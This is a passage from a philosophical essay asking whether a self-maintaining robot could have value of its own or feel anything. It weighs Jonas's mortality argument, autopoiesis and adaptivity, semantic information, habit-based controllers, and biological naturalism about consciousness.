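5. Nothing has value of its own unless its own activity keeps renewing it.
6. Only living things keep renewing themselves by their own activity.
7. So only living things have value of their own.

The first three premises, if true, show that precariousness is sufficient for value. Something else might be sufficient too, so the argument relies on premises 5 and 6 to exclude robots. Jonas suggests premise 5 when he calls mortality "the narrow door through which value" entered an indifferent universe. On this view, a diamond has nothing to succeed or fail at, because it can lie in a drawer for a million years without doing anything.

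Weber and Varela use sugar to illustrate premise 3. Sucrose can form a gradient in water and pass through a cell membrane whether or not anything eats it. It is food only for something, such as a bacterium, whose metabolism can use it to keep going. So the value of sugar depends on how it affects the bacterium, not on the sugar alone or on an observer's opinion.

Jonas holds that an organism's goal is to continue its own form of activity, not to last as long as possible. If permanence were all that mattered, he says, life should not have started. On this view, a robot that lasts a century in storage isn't doing well just because it has lasted.

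### Does self-renewal give an organism an end?

Premise 2 is the most doubtful step in the first half of the argument because it moves from how a thing persists to the claim that the thing has an end. A candle flame also seems to persist through its own activity. Its heat melts wax, which rises up the wick, vaporises and burns, producing more heat. Covering the flame with a glass puts it out, but few people would say this is bad for the flame.

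Weber and Varela can reply that a flame doesn't produce its own wick or build a membrane, so it doesn't renew itself as a cell does. This difference excludes the flame, but it doesn't explain why building a membrane should give a process a purpose.

A critic can also explain the bacterium without mentioning purposes. Molecules on its surface bind to sugar and affect how it swims, and bacteria that didn't swim towards food left fewer descendants. Weber and Varela call this kind of explanation *teleonomy*, in which organisms behave only *as if* they had purposes. They object that biologists constantly talk about purposes while denying that these exist. This shows that talking about purposes is useful, but such talk might still be shorthand for chemistry and natural selection.

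Premise 2 has a better defence. Chemistry describes a healthy bacterium and a dying one equally well, so we need a further standard to call a bacterium starved or diseased. The bacterium's own continuation can be that standard. It doesn't depend on what we want from the bacterium, since one that makes us ill can still be healthy. This makes it reasonable to say that things can go badly for a bacterium, but it doesn't show that the bacterium has an end in the way a hungry person does.

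Jonas's appeal to inner experience doesn't close that gap. We know our own striving through hunger and fear, and if Damasio is right, bacteria feel neither. Weber and Varela attribute a subjective perspective even to the simplest forms of life, while Damasio told Nautilus that bacteria regulate themselves "without having a self". The argument for value is safer without the claim about subjectivity, because it requires the bacterium to have its own standard of success but not to be aware of it.

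The argument also fits some organisms better than others. Weber and Varela don't think a multicellular animal is autopoietic in its own right. They say it inherits its autonomy through the organisation of its nervous system. An oak has no nervous system, so on this account it's unclear why drought should be bad for the oak as well as for each of its cells. Defenders could say that the oak's roots, leaves and wood keep one another alive, so the whole tree renews itself. This is plausible, but Weber and Varela reserve autopoiesis in the strict sense for cells, so the defence relies on mutual maintenance among parts instead.

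### Di Paolo's amendment

Even for a single cell, autopoiesis can't explain why some conditions are better than others. It doesn't come in degrees, so it only separates living from dead. A bacterium with plenty of energy in reserve and one that will starve within the hour are both autopoietic, because both are still producing their own components and membranes.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that graded value also requires adaptivity. An adaptive system distinguishes changes that take it towards the limits of its viability from changes that take it away, and uses this distinction to turn back before it reaches a limit.

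A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient shows how little machinery this can take. *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. As it swims, it compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, it tends to swim for longer before it tumbles again.

Suppose a bacterium swims at 20 micrometres per second, for 1.5 seconds when heading straight up the sugar gradient and for 1 second when heading straight down. One run in each direction takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 down, leaving it 10 micrometres closer to the sugar. It can approach the sugar without locating it first, just by swimming for longer when the concentration is rising.

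We could grade the bacterium's condition without adaptivity, by measuring how far its energy reserve is above the level at which it dies. Di Paolo requires adaptivity because that grading would be ours. When the bacterium responds differently to rising and falling sugar, the difference between better and worse affects how the bacterium itself works.

A bacterium's response can't be the whole standard for what is good for it, though. *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that resemble its food but that it can't use. If whatever it pursued were good for it, these chemicals would be too, and it could never make a mistake. Swimming towards them counts as a mistake only because the bacterium's survival provides a separate standard.

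Some harms also produce no response at all. Carbon monoxide is bad for a sleeping family even though none of them can smell it. So adaptivity can't require a system to detect everything that is bad for it. It is better understood as a general capacity to monitor and improve its condition in some respects. A system with this capacity can still be harmed by things it doesn't detect.

Our robot has something like adaptivity, since it heads for its charger before its battery runs out. Zeleny's simulated membrane is less adaptive, because nothing in it detects that it is close to falling apart. However, Di Paolo requires autopoiesis as well as adaptivity, and the robot still doesn't qualify because its activity doesn't produce the robot itself.

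### Does precariousness require metabolism?

A precarious system ceases to exist unless its own activity keeps renewing it. A risk of destruction isn't enough, because an axe can destroy a vase as well as a robot, and nothing the vase does affects whether it survives. This supports Damasio's view that being destructible by an axe is the wrong kind of vulnerability, but it doesn't yet show that the right kind requires metabolism.

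If an underwater robot has a leaking hull and its pump stops, the sea floods it and ruins its circuits beyond repair. The robot's continued existence depends on what it does, but it has no metabolism and isn't rebuilding anything.

Defenders of the argument can answer that the pump only protects a body that already exists. On a dry dock, the robot can stay intact with the pump off. An active bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself even in the most favorable surroundings, because its molecules break down. This answer explains why Jonas's argument is about renewal and not just self-protection.

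The frozen spore makes that answer harder to defend. Premise 1 is false of the spore while it is frozen, because it continues to exist without doing anything. Yet boiling it would seem to be bad for it. We could say that premise 1 applies to an organism over its active life, and that a spore keeps its value while its activity is suspended. But then the fact that a robot can survive being switched off doesn't rule out its having value of its own, just as it didn't rule out its being alive. We would have to look at what the robot does when it is running.

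Our robot still fails that test, but now because it doesn't renew itself even while it is running, rather than because someone can plug it in a week later.

### A robot with decaying parts

The Nautilus interviewer asked about vulnerability to decay. Engineers could give a robot this vulnerability in several ways, some more relevant to the argument than others.

The easiest way to make a robot's working life depend on its activity would be to add a line of code that permanently disables it after thirty days unless it performs some task. But this threat is artificial, because the robot would carry on if someone deleted the line. The line resembles the rule that makes links disintegrate in Zeleny's model.

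A second robot might have joints made of a soft material that rots within a month. This decay is physical, so no one can remove it by editing a program. But if the robot can do nothing about its joints, it decays like a cardboard box in the rain. It is mortal but not precarious, because nothing it does keeps it in existence.

Now suppose the robot can replace its own parts. It has 60 of them, each of which lasts 30 days, and it fetches and fits 2 new ones a day. After a month it contains none of its original parts. If it stops replacing them, it begins to fall apart, and eventually it can no longer fit replacements. Like Jonas's organism, it keeps its form by changing its matter, and it must keep doing so to exist.

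This robot seems to meet the condition in premise 2, but it has no metabolism in the full sense, because it doesn't make the parts it installs. Defenders of the argument have two main replies.

One objection is that the robot isn't really renewing itself, because a factory makes its parts. The Truss Links faced the same objection, and it fits autopoiesis well. But precariousness alone doesn't support it, because the robot will cease to exist if it stops replacing its parts, whoever made them. Defenders of the objection therefore need to explain why making the parts matters to value as well as to life.

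The other reply is to accept that such a robot would have value of its own, and add that it would be alive. Weber and Varela could say this about a machine that also made its own parts. No self-renewing machine would then be a counterexample to premise 6, because it would count as living. But the argument would no longer give us a reason to deny value to a machine because it is a machine. If defenders call anything that renews itself alive, "only living things have value of their own" is also nearly true by definition, which was the problem with the first reading of "biological value".

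### Is a goal less a robot's own if a designer installed it?

Engineers made our robot seek its charger because they wanted clean floors, and it can't clean with a flat battery. The goal may therefore seem to be theirs and not the robot's own. Weber and Varela distinguish artefacts from organisms in the same way. They say that an artefact always serves an external purpose that people made it or use it for, while an organism has the purpose of keeping itself in existence.

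One objection is that organisms didn't choose their goals either. The bacterium's tendency to swim towards sugar came from natural selection, so if a goal is borrowed whenever it comes from outside, the bacterium's goal is borrowed too.

Defenders can answer that the robot's goals come from a designer who wanted something, while natural selection has no purposes to pass on to the bacterium. But a goal isn't the bacterium's own just because it belongs to no one else. For example, no one designed the course of a river, but reaching the sea still isn't the river's goal.

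Having a designer doesn't stop a thing from having goals of its own. Engineers have altered bacteria to produce human insulin. They may destroy the bacteria once they have the insulin they wanted, but poison in the tank is still bad for the bacteria, not only for the company. Similarly, parents may have a child because they need help on the farm, but their purpose doesn't determine what is good for the child.

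It is also hard to derive an organism's own good from natural selection. In the passage that Good Medicine quotes, Damasio says that the paramount value for whole organisms is healthy survival to an age "compatible with reproductive success". Many female octopuses stop eating while they guard their eggs and die at about the time the eggs hatch. Selection may favour this because it helps their offspring, but starvation still seems bad for the octopus. A mule can be well or ill even though it has no prospect of reproducing. If an organism's good were whatever selection favoured, we couldn't make sense of either case.

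Weber and Varela have a better answer, based on what the goal does now rather than where it came from. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes a similar approach, which grounds biological purpose in organisation that maintains and determines itself. On this view, the bacterium's goal is its own because the bacterium exists only through the activity that serves that goal.

We can see the difference by changing what each of them pursues. If engineers reprogram our robot to look for red squares instead of its charger, its battery runs flat and it stops, but its body stays intact because it never depended on finding the charger. If they alter a bacterium so that it swims away from food, it starves and then disintegrates. Avoiding food hasn't become good for the bacterium, because it still needs food to stay in existence.

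This is a good reason to think that our robot's goal belongs to the people who built it. But the reason depends entirely on how the robot is organised now, so it wouldn't apply to a designed robot that had to keep rebuilding itself to exist. If the bacterium's goal is its own because of what the goal does for the bacterium now, that robot's goal would be its own too, even though engineers put it there.

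## Can a system that is not alive have value of its own?

A robot that kept rebuilding itself might count as alive, so it wouldn't show that value can exist without life. Another approach is to define value, or something close to it, without mentioning life, and then see which systems have it.

### Information that helps a system persist

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose that information is meaningful to a physical system, whether a rock, a hurricane or a cell, if the system needs it to keep existing. Standard information theory measures only correlation. The width of a tree's rings correlates with past rainfall, but this doesn't make the rings meaningful to the tree. Economists can say that news about share prices is valuable to a trader because it increases her profits, but they have to assume that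 she wants profits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose continued existence because they wanted a goal that doesn't depend on an outside observer.

One way to test whether a system's information about its surroundings helps it survive is to scramble the match between the two. Suppose many birds have each hidden food in a different patch of forest, and we swap the birds between patches at random. Each bird still remembers where it hid its food, but the memory doesn't fit its new patch, so the bird is more likely to starve within a year. Swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them crumble any faster.

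The *viability function*, V, measures how well a system is persisting at a chosen later time. The value of the information is then

value of information = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Suppose a robot has enough charge for one trip, and its charger is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The robot's memory of the charger's position is correct 90% of the time. If V is the probability of survival, V(actual) is 0.9. Scrambling breaks the link between the memory and the charger's position, so the robot goes to the correct side half the time and V(scrambled) is 0.5. The memory is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If it were wrong 90% of the time, it would be worth 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the robot would survive more often by guessing.

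Only some of the information a system has about its surroundings helps it survive. In one of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's models, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contains food. It has about 2.32 bits of information about the food's location, enough to identify the exact place. But it can eat from a neighbouring place, so it makes no difference which of the middle three places has the food. Only about 1.37 of those bits help it survive.

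The definition doesn't mention cells or metabolism, so it can apply to a robot as easily as to a bird. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that having a lot of meaningful information is necessary for being alive, but perhaps not sufficient.

### What should count as persisting?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider survival probability as a measure of viability, but the measure they adopt is negative entropy:

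V = Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x. Entropy is high when the system could be in any of many states, so V is high when the system stays within a few. They cite an estimate that for every arrangement of its atoms that makes a living *E. coli*, there are around 2^46,000,000 possible arrangements. When a bacterium dies and falls apart, it drifts into this much larger set and its entropy rises. An advantage of negative entropy is that nobody has to list the arrangements that count as alive.

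The measure works less well for a robot that stays intact when it stops. Suppose we distinguish only two states, running and stopped. With the 90% accurate memory, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and scrambling the memory raises it to 1 bit, so the memory is worth about 0.53 bits. If the memory is always wrong, the robot is certain to stop, so the entropy is 0 and the memory is worth 1 bit. The measure therefore assigns more value to a memory that guarantees failure than to one that usually leads the robot to the charger.

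Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy without being viable. They avoid this problem in their model by treating death as a high-entropy state, which suits an animal that rots but not a robot with a flat battery. For robots, survival probability is the better measure, but then someone has to decide what counts as survival. If it means only that the body stays intact, a robot with a flat battery has survived, and knowing where the charger is may be worth almost nothing.

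Kolchinsky and Wolpert emphasise that the scientist chooses the viability function, which seems to bring back the outside observer they wanted to avoid. They reply that persistence is a much less arbitrary standard than profit, because it applies to any physical system and an agent has to keep existing to achieve almost any other goal.

This is a good reason to measure persistence, but it doesn't show that persisting is good for the system. A fence that keeps quarry machines away from a rock makes the rock more likely to last, and we could calculate by how much, but few people would conclude that the fence is good for the rock. The 0.4 in the toy case likewise measures how much the memory contributes to the robot's survival. To conclude that the memory is good for the robot, we must also assume that surviving is good for the robot.

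### Habits that keep themselves going

Patterns of behaviour, like bodies, can persist. People walk on a path across a field because the grass there is short, and the grass stays short because they walk on it. In 2003, Di Paolo proposed that a robot's habits might sustain themselves in a similar way and give it norms, or standards by which its actions can succeed or fail. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, quote his suggestion that we might give robots "the mechanisms for acquiring a way of life" rather than life itself.

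According to *Bringing Forth Within*, the norms would come from the conditions a habit needs to last, such as frequent enough repetition. Some actions therefore keep the habit going and others let it lapse, which gives it something like a viability range. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* also treats habits as a source of norms that don't come from metabolism.

Egbert and Barandiaran built a simulation to show how such habits could form. As their robot moves, its controller creates nodes, each of which stores the sensor readings and motor settings at that moment and how they were changing. When the robot is in a similar state again, the nodes from similar states make its motors change as they did before and draw the robot back towards familiar states.

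Each node has a weight that determines how strongly it affects the motors:

rate of change of weight = −1 + 10d

Here d is 1 when the robot's current state matches the node exactly, and close to 0 when the two are far apart. A node's weight therefore rises by 9 per unit of time during an exact match and falls by about 1 when the robot's state is far from the node. A node that alternated between these extremes would keep its weight only if it matched exactly at least a tenth of the time.

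In one experiment, a training program steered the robot for 100 units of time, towards a light in some runs and away from it in others. The habit controller then took over. Every 50 units, Egbert and Barandiaran moved the robot to a random place, but it continued to approach or avoid the light as it had in training. One robot that had learned to wiggle on its way to the light kept wiggling. These behaviours lasted longer than unused nodes would have taken to lose most of their influence, so the robot was sustaining them by repeating them.

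In another experiment, the robot received no training, and its controller started with 5,000 randomly generated nodes. The robot still fell into repetitive patterns, which Egbert and Barandiaran sorted by eye into five groups. In one pattern, it kept moving around the light in a square with rounded corners.

These habits are precarious, though they have no metabolism. If something stops the robot from performing a habit, the habit's nodes fade and it disappears. This challenges the premise in Jonas's argument that only living things renew themselves by their own activity. A defender of the premise could answer that the nodes fade only because the equation includes the −1. If it were removed, the habit would last without practice, just as Zeleny's membrane would last if he deleted the rule that breaks its links. But engineers could build a controller whose memory physically decayed, and this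 answer wouldn't apply to it.

A bigger problem is that what sustains a habit may be bad for whoever has it. Wearing gloves all day threatens a nail-biter's habit but is good for the nail-biter. Egbert and Barandiaran accept that a habit can harm its "host". A robot that had learned to avoid light might keep avoiding it even if its only charger stood under a lamp. The habit supplies a standard for what the robot does, but not for what is good for it.

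The gloves seem bad for the habit itself only in the sense that a new road is bad for an old footpath. If so, the example also casts doubt on Jonas's premise that anything that exists by renewing itself has its own continuation as an end.

Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether a single habit is enough for genuine autonomy or whether it takes a network of habits that regulate one another. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022) continues the work with a new habit-based controller. A network would be more relevant to the robot's own good if its habits together kept the robot in working order, but then the standard would be the robot's survival rather than the survival of the habits.

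### Self-concern and mortality

Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, focuses on the survival of the whole system. He imagines an artificial agent that correctly identifies threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten. Its classifications matter to its designers, but the agent lacks self-concern, which Sims defines as a system's tendency, when something disturbs it, to bring about states compatible with its continued self-maintenance.

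Sims doesn't use "concern" to mean worry, a belief, a desire or any kind of self-awareness. The systems that make up an ageing person's body may gradually lose their self-concern in his sense even as the person worries more about dying.

According to Sims, self-concern in organisms requires three features. An organism takes in energy and uses it to maintain its boundary and produce itself. The parts of its body that meet the outside world carry information about the organism's state as well as its surroundings. Its parts also share a common fate to some degree, because they support one another.

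Our cleaning robot has at most some of this. It seeks out energy but doesn't use it to produce itself. A bumper that detected both collisions and its own cracks would carry both kinds of information. The robot's parts depend on one another to work, but not to stay intact. If its computer burns out, its wheels are undamaged, whereas a dog's legs start to decay soon after its heart stops.

Sims thinks it may be enough for a machine to have processes that work like the biological ones, without copying them, and he hopes something like genuine self-concern could then emerge. Later designs such as the *Interoceptive machine framework* of 2026 give a robot an incentive to look after its body, but the designer still decides how much that incentive counts.

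Mortal computation gives a program and its hardware a common fate by making them inseparable. Ororbia and Friston support it partly because computing within a computer's memory could save a lot of energy. In a conventional computer, moving data between the memory and the processor uses nearly 100 times as much power as calculating with it. They also argue that intelligent behaviour is closely connected to persisting in an environment that could end the system's existence. On this view, the possibility of death affects a creature's behaviour long before it dies.

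The energy argument has nothing to do with value, since a calculation that uses less energy isn't better for the computer. The argument about death is more relevant, but being impossible to copy doesn't give a thing value of its own. If the only copy of a diary burns, the loss may be terrible for its owner, but it isn't bad for the diary. Being impossible to copy doesn't seem necessary for value either. If a biochemist could make a perfect duplicate of a bacterium, poison would still be bad for the original.

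The idea of mortal computation, in which a system's knowledge exists only in its own hardware, is more helpful for identifying what would have the value. Suppose a company's robots upload everything they learn to a server, and a replacement downloads it whenever one of them breaks. It is hard to say whether the breakage is a death or the loss of a replaceable part. If each robot's knowledge were confined to its own hardware, we would have a stronger case for treating each robot as a separate individual with its own survival at stake.

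### Flames and hurricanes

If value comes from keeping oneself going, even a hurricane seems to have it. A hurricane runs on heat that flows from the warm sea to the cold air high above. Its winds speed up evaporation, which supplies more of this heat and helps keep them blowing. Over land, the hurricane loses this supply and dies down. Yet hardly anyone thinks that reaching land is bad for the hurricane, or that a glass placed over a candle is bad for the flame.

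One reply is to require a system to have different parts that maintain one another. But whether a candle flame passes this test depends on how finely we divide it into parts. The flame melts the wax that feeds it and heats the gases around it, which rise and pull in fresh air. If we count the supply of wax and the supply of air as separate parts, each helps the other continue.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test is better at excluding hurricanes. If we moved hurricanes to other places with warm seas and cool air, they would be in about the same condition an hour later. They depend on warm water, but they don't use information about where it is. We could therefore say that a system has value of its own only if it uses information to persist.

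Requiring information about the outside world would be too strict. A heavily sedated patient may use hardly any information about the room she is in, but an infection is still bad for her. Her body continues to regulate itself, so some parts of it must carry information about others. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that their approach could also cover this internal information. If we count it, the requirement becomes very close to adaptivity, because a system can't move away from the limits of its viability without some information about how near they are.

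### Does adaptivity exclude the right things?

A candle flame doesn't seem adaptive, because nothing in it detects that it is about to go out. But when a flame runs short of wax, it shrinks and so burns less, which looks a little like rationing.

We can tell the difference by asking whether the response could be removed while the rest of the process continued. A bacterium that has lost its sugar sensors can still digest sugar, though it no longer swims towards it. Our robot can still drive with its battery gauge disconnected. But we can't stop a flame from shrinking and leave the rest of the burning unchanged, because the shrinking is just burning with less fuel. Adaptivity should therefore require a mechanism distinct from the process it protects. This excludes both the candle flame and the hurricane.

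Requiring a system to be precarious and adaptive doesn't exclude every flame. A gas burner could use its flame's heat to generate the electricity that holds its gas valve open. When a draught cools the flame, a sensor opens the valve wider. If the flame goes out, the power fails and the valve shuts. This flame is precarious because it exists only as long as its own heat keeps the gas flowing. The burner is adaptive because it detects that the flame is weakening and responds before the flame goes out. But it would be odd to say that a draught is bad for the flame itself.

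We could accept this odd result or look for something the burner lacks. The flame powers the valve and the sensor but doesn't maintain them, and they stay intact when it goes out. A bacterium's activity, by contrast, maintains the molecules that do its sensing and swimming, which would otherwise break down. So one option is to require a system's activity to maintain the parts that regulate it, as well as the process those parts regulate.

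This would exclude the burner without requiring metabolism. It would also exclude our cleaning robot, because that robot does not maintain its battery gauge. But a robot would qualify if it continually detected its failing parts and replaced them in time, provided those parts included its sensors, its controller and the arm that fits the replacements. It would qualify even though a factory made all the parts.

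The extra requirement has a justification independent of the awkward example it excludes. If the regulator is a separate device that lasts whether or not it does its job, its success or failure matters only for something else, such as the flame or the person who wants heat. If its work keeps the regulator itself in existence, a single system both does the work and depends on its success. This makes it more reasonable to speak of the system's own good, though it doesn't prove that the system has one.

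### Functions that come from history

The selected-effects account, which requires neither precariousness nor adaptivity, defines a part's function as the effect that explains why parts of that kind exist. The function of hearts is to pump blood because creatures whose hearts pumped blood left more descendants. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't why animals have them. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example involving information, a frog flicks out its tongue at small black spots because such spots were often flies in its ancestors' surroundings.

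If we count designers' choices as a kind of selection, artefacts have functions in the same way. The function of our robot's battery gauge is to measure charge, because engineers chose gauges that did so. A broken gauge is still *supposed* to measure charge, so it can malfunction. This gives a standard of success and failure that applies to both organisms and machines, whether or not the machines are alive.

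But a function need not be good for the thing that has it. A honeybee's sting has the function of defending the colony, but performing that function can kill the bee. When a worker stings a mammal, the barbs usually hold the sting in the skin, and the bee fatally tears itself open as it pulls away. A landmine's trigger has the function of detonating the mine, but nobody thinks exploding is good for the mine.

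Something can also be good for a creature whose parts have no selected function. If a freak accident assembled an exact duplicate of a healthy dog, the duplicate's heart would have no history of selection and so, on this account, no function. Poison could still stop that heart and kill the duplicate, and it is hard to believe that this would be bad for the original dog but not for the duplicate. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid the selected-effects approach partly for a similar reason. They want a definition based on how a system works now, and it isn't clear how to apply a history of selection to newly designed organisms.

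The selected-effects account therefore shows that standards of success don't require life, but it doesn't show that robots have value of their own. Our robot's charging routine has a function and can fail at it, but the account leaves open whether that failure is bad for the robot.

### What a non-living system would need

Before we can say whether a non-living system has value of its own, we have to identify what would have the value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert let the scientist draw the boundary between system and environment, but suggest that we could look for the boundary that gives the system the most meaningful information. That boundary might enclose a whole fleet of robots rather than one of them. Sims's common fate is a useful further test, because parts that can't last without one another are less likely to be a unit only because an observer groups them together.

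The system would also have to keep itself in existence by its own activity, which would have to maintain the parts that regulate it. The threat to its existence should be physical, such as rotting joints, rather than a line of code that someone could delete. The system should also be adaptive. It could then make mistakes by the standard of its own continued existence, such as replacing a sound part and leaving a failing one in place.

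No robot described so far meets all of these conditions. The Truss Links come closest, but they needed an operator. If they could detect failing links and find replacements on their own, they would meet most of the conditions, though they still wouldn't have a metabolism in the full sense.

Someone who thinks that only living things have value of their own could also require that a system make its own parts. But they would need to defend this condition, because we can't make some of the amino acids we need, and going without them is still bad for us. A robot that had to find finished motors would depend on its surroundings for much more than we do, but it isn't obvious why this difference should mean that nothing is good or bad for the robot.

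A sceptic can deny that anything is good or bad for such a robot, on the grounds that it is only a complicated process that happens to continue. The same could be true of a bacterium, which also has no feelings if Damasio is right. Someone who thinks that poison is bad for the bacterium but decay isn't bad for the robot needs a reason other than that the bacterium is alive.

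## Would a living or self-maintaining robot feel anything?

Things might go well or badly for a robot that detected its failing joints and replaced them in time, but it wouldn't follow that a failing joint hurt. Some people may argue that it would hurt because anything that is alive, or for which things can go well or badly, must feel something, while others may argue that it wouldn't because the robot isn't alive. Both arguments need a premise that connects feeling to being alive or to things going well or badly.

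### From life to feeling

In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, Thompson (2022) considers whether every organism, even a bacterium, can feel. He uses "sentience" to mean the capacity to have feelings, which are pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral. Merely reacting to a stimulus doesn't count, although nineteenth-century physiologists sometimes used the word that way. The biologist Ernst Haeckel called the view that all organisms feel *biopsychism*. Thompson uses *zoopsychism* for the view that only animals do.

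Thompson starts from the theory of life that Varela and Di Paolo developed, in which organisms are autopoietic and adaptive. In brief, the argument from this theory to biopsychism is:

1. Any adaptive system that must keep renewing itself responds to things as good or bad for it.
2. Every organism is such a system.
3. Nothing can respond to things as good or bad for it without feeling drawn to some and repelled by others.
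4. So every organism feels.

The problem is premise 3. Thompson points out that the idea of responding to value doesn't contain the idea of feeling, so the premise isn't true by definition. We also can't infer feeling as the best explanation of how *E. coli* swims toward sugar, because we can explain its path by the mechanism it uses to find sugar, without assuming it feels pleasure.

The psychologist Arthur Reber and the biologist František Baluška argue that we need feeling to explain what cells do. They think cells without it would have only fixed reflexes, which wouldn't have let the earliest organisms cope with a changing environment. But *Stentor*, the single-celled pond organism that interested Ashby, can learn through fairly simple chemistry. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) describes experiments in which repeated mechanical stimulation made the cell less likely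 to contract. Calcium signals and an enzyme alter the receptors on its surface, and the cell can pass this change on to its daughters when it divides. This explanation of how it learns doesn't involve feeling.

This doesn't show that *Stentor* feels nothing. A complete account of the chemistry in a dog's nerves wouldn't mention pain either, but we don't conclude that dogs feel no pain.

Reber and Baluška also point to anaesthetics, which make people unconscious and stop some single-celled organisms, such as paramecia, from responding to stimuli. If these drugs always worked by switching off feeling, paramecia would have to be capable of feeling. Critics answer that anaesthetics affect many processes in a cell, so they could stop it from responding whether or not it had feelings.

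Premise 1 causes a different difficulty, because Thompson says that immune systems and insect colonies may also keep themselves going in the required way, but we don't think of a colony as a single creature that feels. The premises also don't mention cells, so they would apply to an adaptive robot that had to keep renewing itself. Thompson sets artificial sentience aside, but someone who thinks bacteria feel *because* they respond to value should think such a robot feels too.

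Another defence of biopsychism is Jonas's appeal to our own experience of being alive. Thompson has some sympathy with it but points out that it concerns how we come to understand life at all. It doesn't show whether sugar is pleasant to a particular bacterium.

### Does feeling need a nervous system?

Thompson also considers the case for restricting feeling to animals inconclusive. He tentatively supported the restriction in 2007 but no longer finds his reasons compelling. For example, some researchers have suggested that neurons can feel because they are electrically excitable, but bacteria, amoebae and plant cells are excitable too. Large networks of neurons produce electrical patterns that change as we fall asleep and wake up, but we don't know whether feeling requires such patterns.

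Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose a behavioural marker of consciousness called unlimited associative learning, which they argue only conscious animals are capable of. An animal with this ability can learn that a new combination of sights and smells predicts food, even when the food comes after a delay, and can then build further associations on the first. They find it in most vertebrates, octopuses and squid, and insects such as honeybees.

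The marker can't show that an animal feels nothing, because an animal might feel pain without being able to learn so flexibly. It is also hard to check that the marker works, because we would need to know independently which animals are conscious, and that would require a theory of consciousness that someone had already checked. Thompson thinks researchers can't avoid this circle. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith decided against feeling in bacteria partly because what they do didn't seem to him to involve it. Thompson has watched films of bacteria and has no difficulty seeing feeling in them, but neither impression is much evidence.

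Damasio holds that feeling requires a nervous system, though he places the origin of value in living tissue, including that of bacteria. In the 2026 Nautilus interview, he separates sensing from feeling. Bacteria and plants sense their surroundings and respond to them. To feel, an organism must also represent the state of its own body, and he thinks only a nervous system can do this. When someone can't breathe, for instance, the brainstem detects the lack of oxygen and makes the person gasp and struggle. Damasio counts all mammals and birds as conscious, along with fish and probably most reptiles.

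Our cleaning robot complicates this distinction. Its gauge measures its battery's state, and its controller combines that reading with the temperature of its motors. If central information about one's own body were enough for feeling, the robot would qualify more easily than a bacterium. Damasio therefore has to say either that the controller isn't enough like a nervous system or that the robot's body must be alive for it to feel.

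Damasio's main evidence comes from patients who had completely lost consciousness. He told Nautilus that he and his colleagues had investigated many such people, and that all of them had damage to the brainstem rather than the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. Extensive damage to the cortex also impairs consciousness, but not in the same way. The brainstem receives signals from the heart, lungs and gut, partly through the vagus nerve, and Damasio concludes that consciousness arises from the images of the body's interior that these signals provide.

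The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that people need a working brainstem to be conscious. The brainstem helps keep the cortex awake, so damage to it could abolish consciousness even if feelings arose in the cortex. Studying only patients who have lost consciousness also can't show how many people with similar damage remain conscious. And the evidence doesn't directly concern robots or octopuses, whose nervous systems are laid out very differently from ours.

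The patients were alive, and their cells were metabolising, but they had apparently lost all feeling. So a human body can be alive without the person being conscious. Reber and Baluška could say that each cell still has feelings, since they think cells in a larger organism keep their individual sentience. But we couldn't tell from the patients' behaviour whether this was true.

### Seth's biological naturalism

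Inferring that a robot can't feel because it isn't alive assumes that feeling requires life. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defends a cautious version of this assumption. He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and he challenges the idea that carrying out the right computation is enough for it. He thinks conscious machines are unlikely on AI's current path but become more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

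One reason to take metabolism seriously is that the brain's computation can't be neatly separated from its energy supply. According to the page for Alex O'Connor's interview with Seth, *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism too. Bishop and Nasuto give the example of ATP, the molecule that powers the pumps a neuron needs to fire. Outside the cell, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which mostly inhibits firing and acts more slowly. A neuron's behaviour therefore depends partly on its recent energy use.

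But a programmer could add ATP and adenosine to a simulation, just as *Creatures* simulates the norns' chemicals. The example shows that a good model of the brain may need to include metabolism, but it doesn't show that feeling requires actual metabolism.

Every creature that we are confident can feel is alive, is made of carbon compounds, and shares a common ancestor with the others. We can't tell from this pattern which of these features matters, so it doesn't establish Seth's view. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel complains that it isn't always clear which property animals have that computers lack, or why it matters.

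Several commentaries on Seth's article make similar points. Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* calls Seth's position indispensable for a balanced science of AI consciousness, but notes that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Self-regulation isn't, since our robot also regulates itself. *Diverse Intelligence* goes further and cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials as a reason to doubt that we can place convincing limits on what a conscious system could be made of.

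Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's general position but thinks he is probably wrong to combine it with an ambitious form of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they fail. The combination is awkward for someone who wants to deny that our robot feels anything, because a robot can also predict its battery level and correct the prediction. If prediction explained feeling, Seth would still need to say why the predictor has to be alive.

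### Is computation only in the eye of the beholder?

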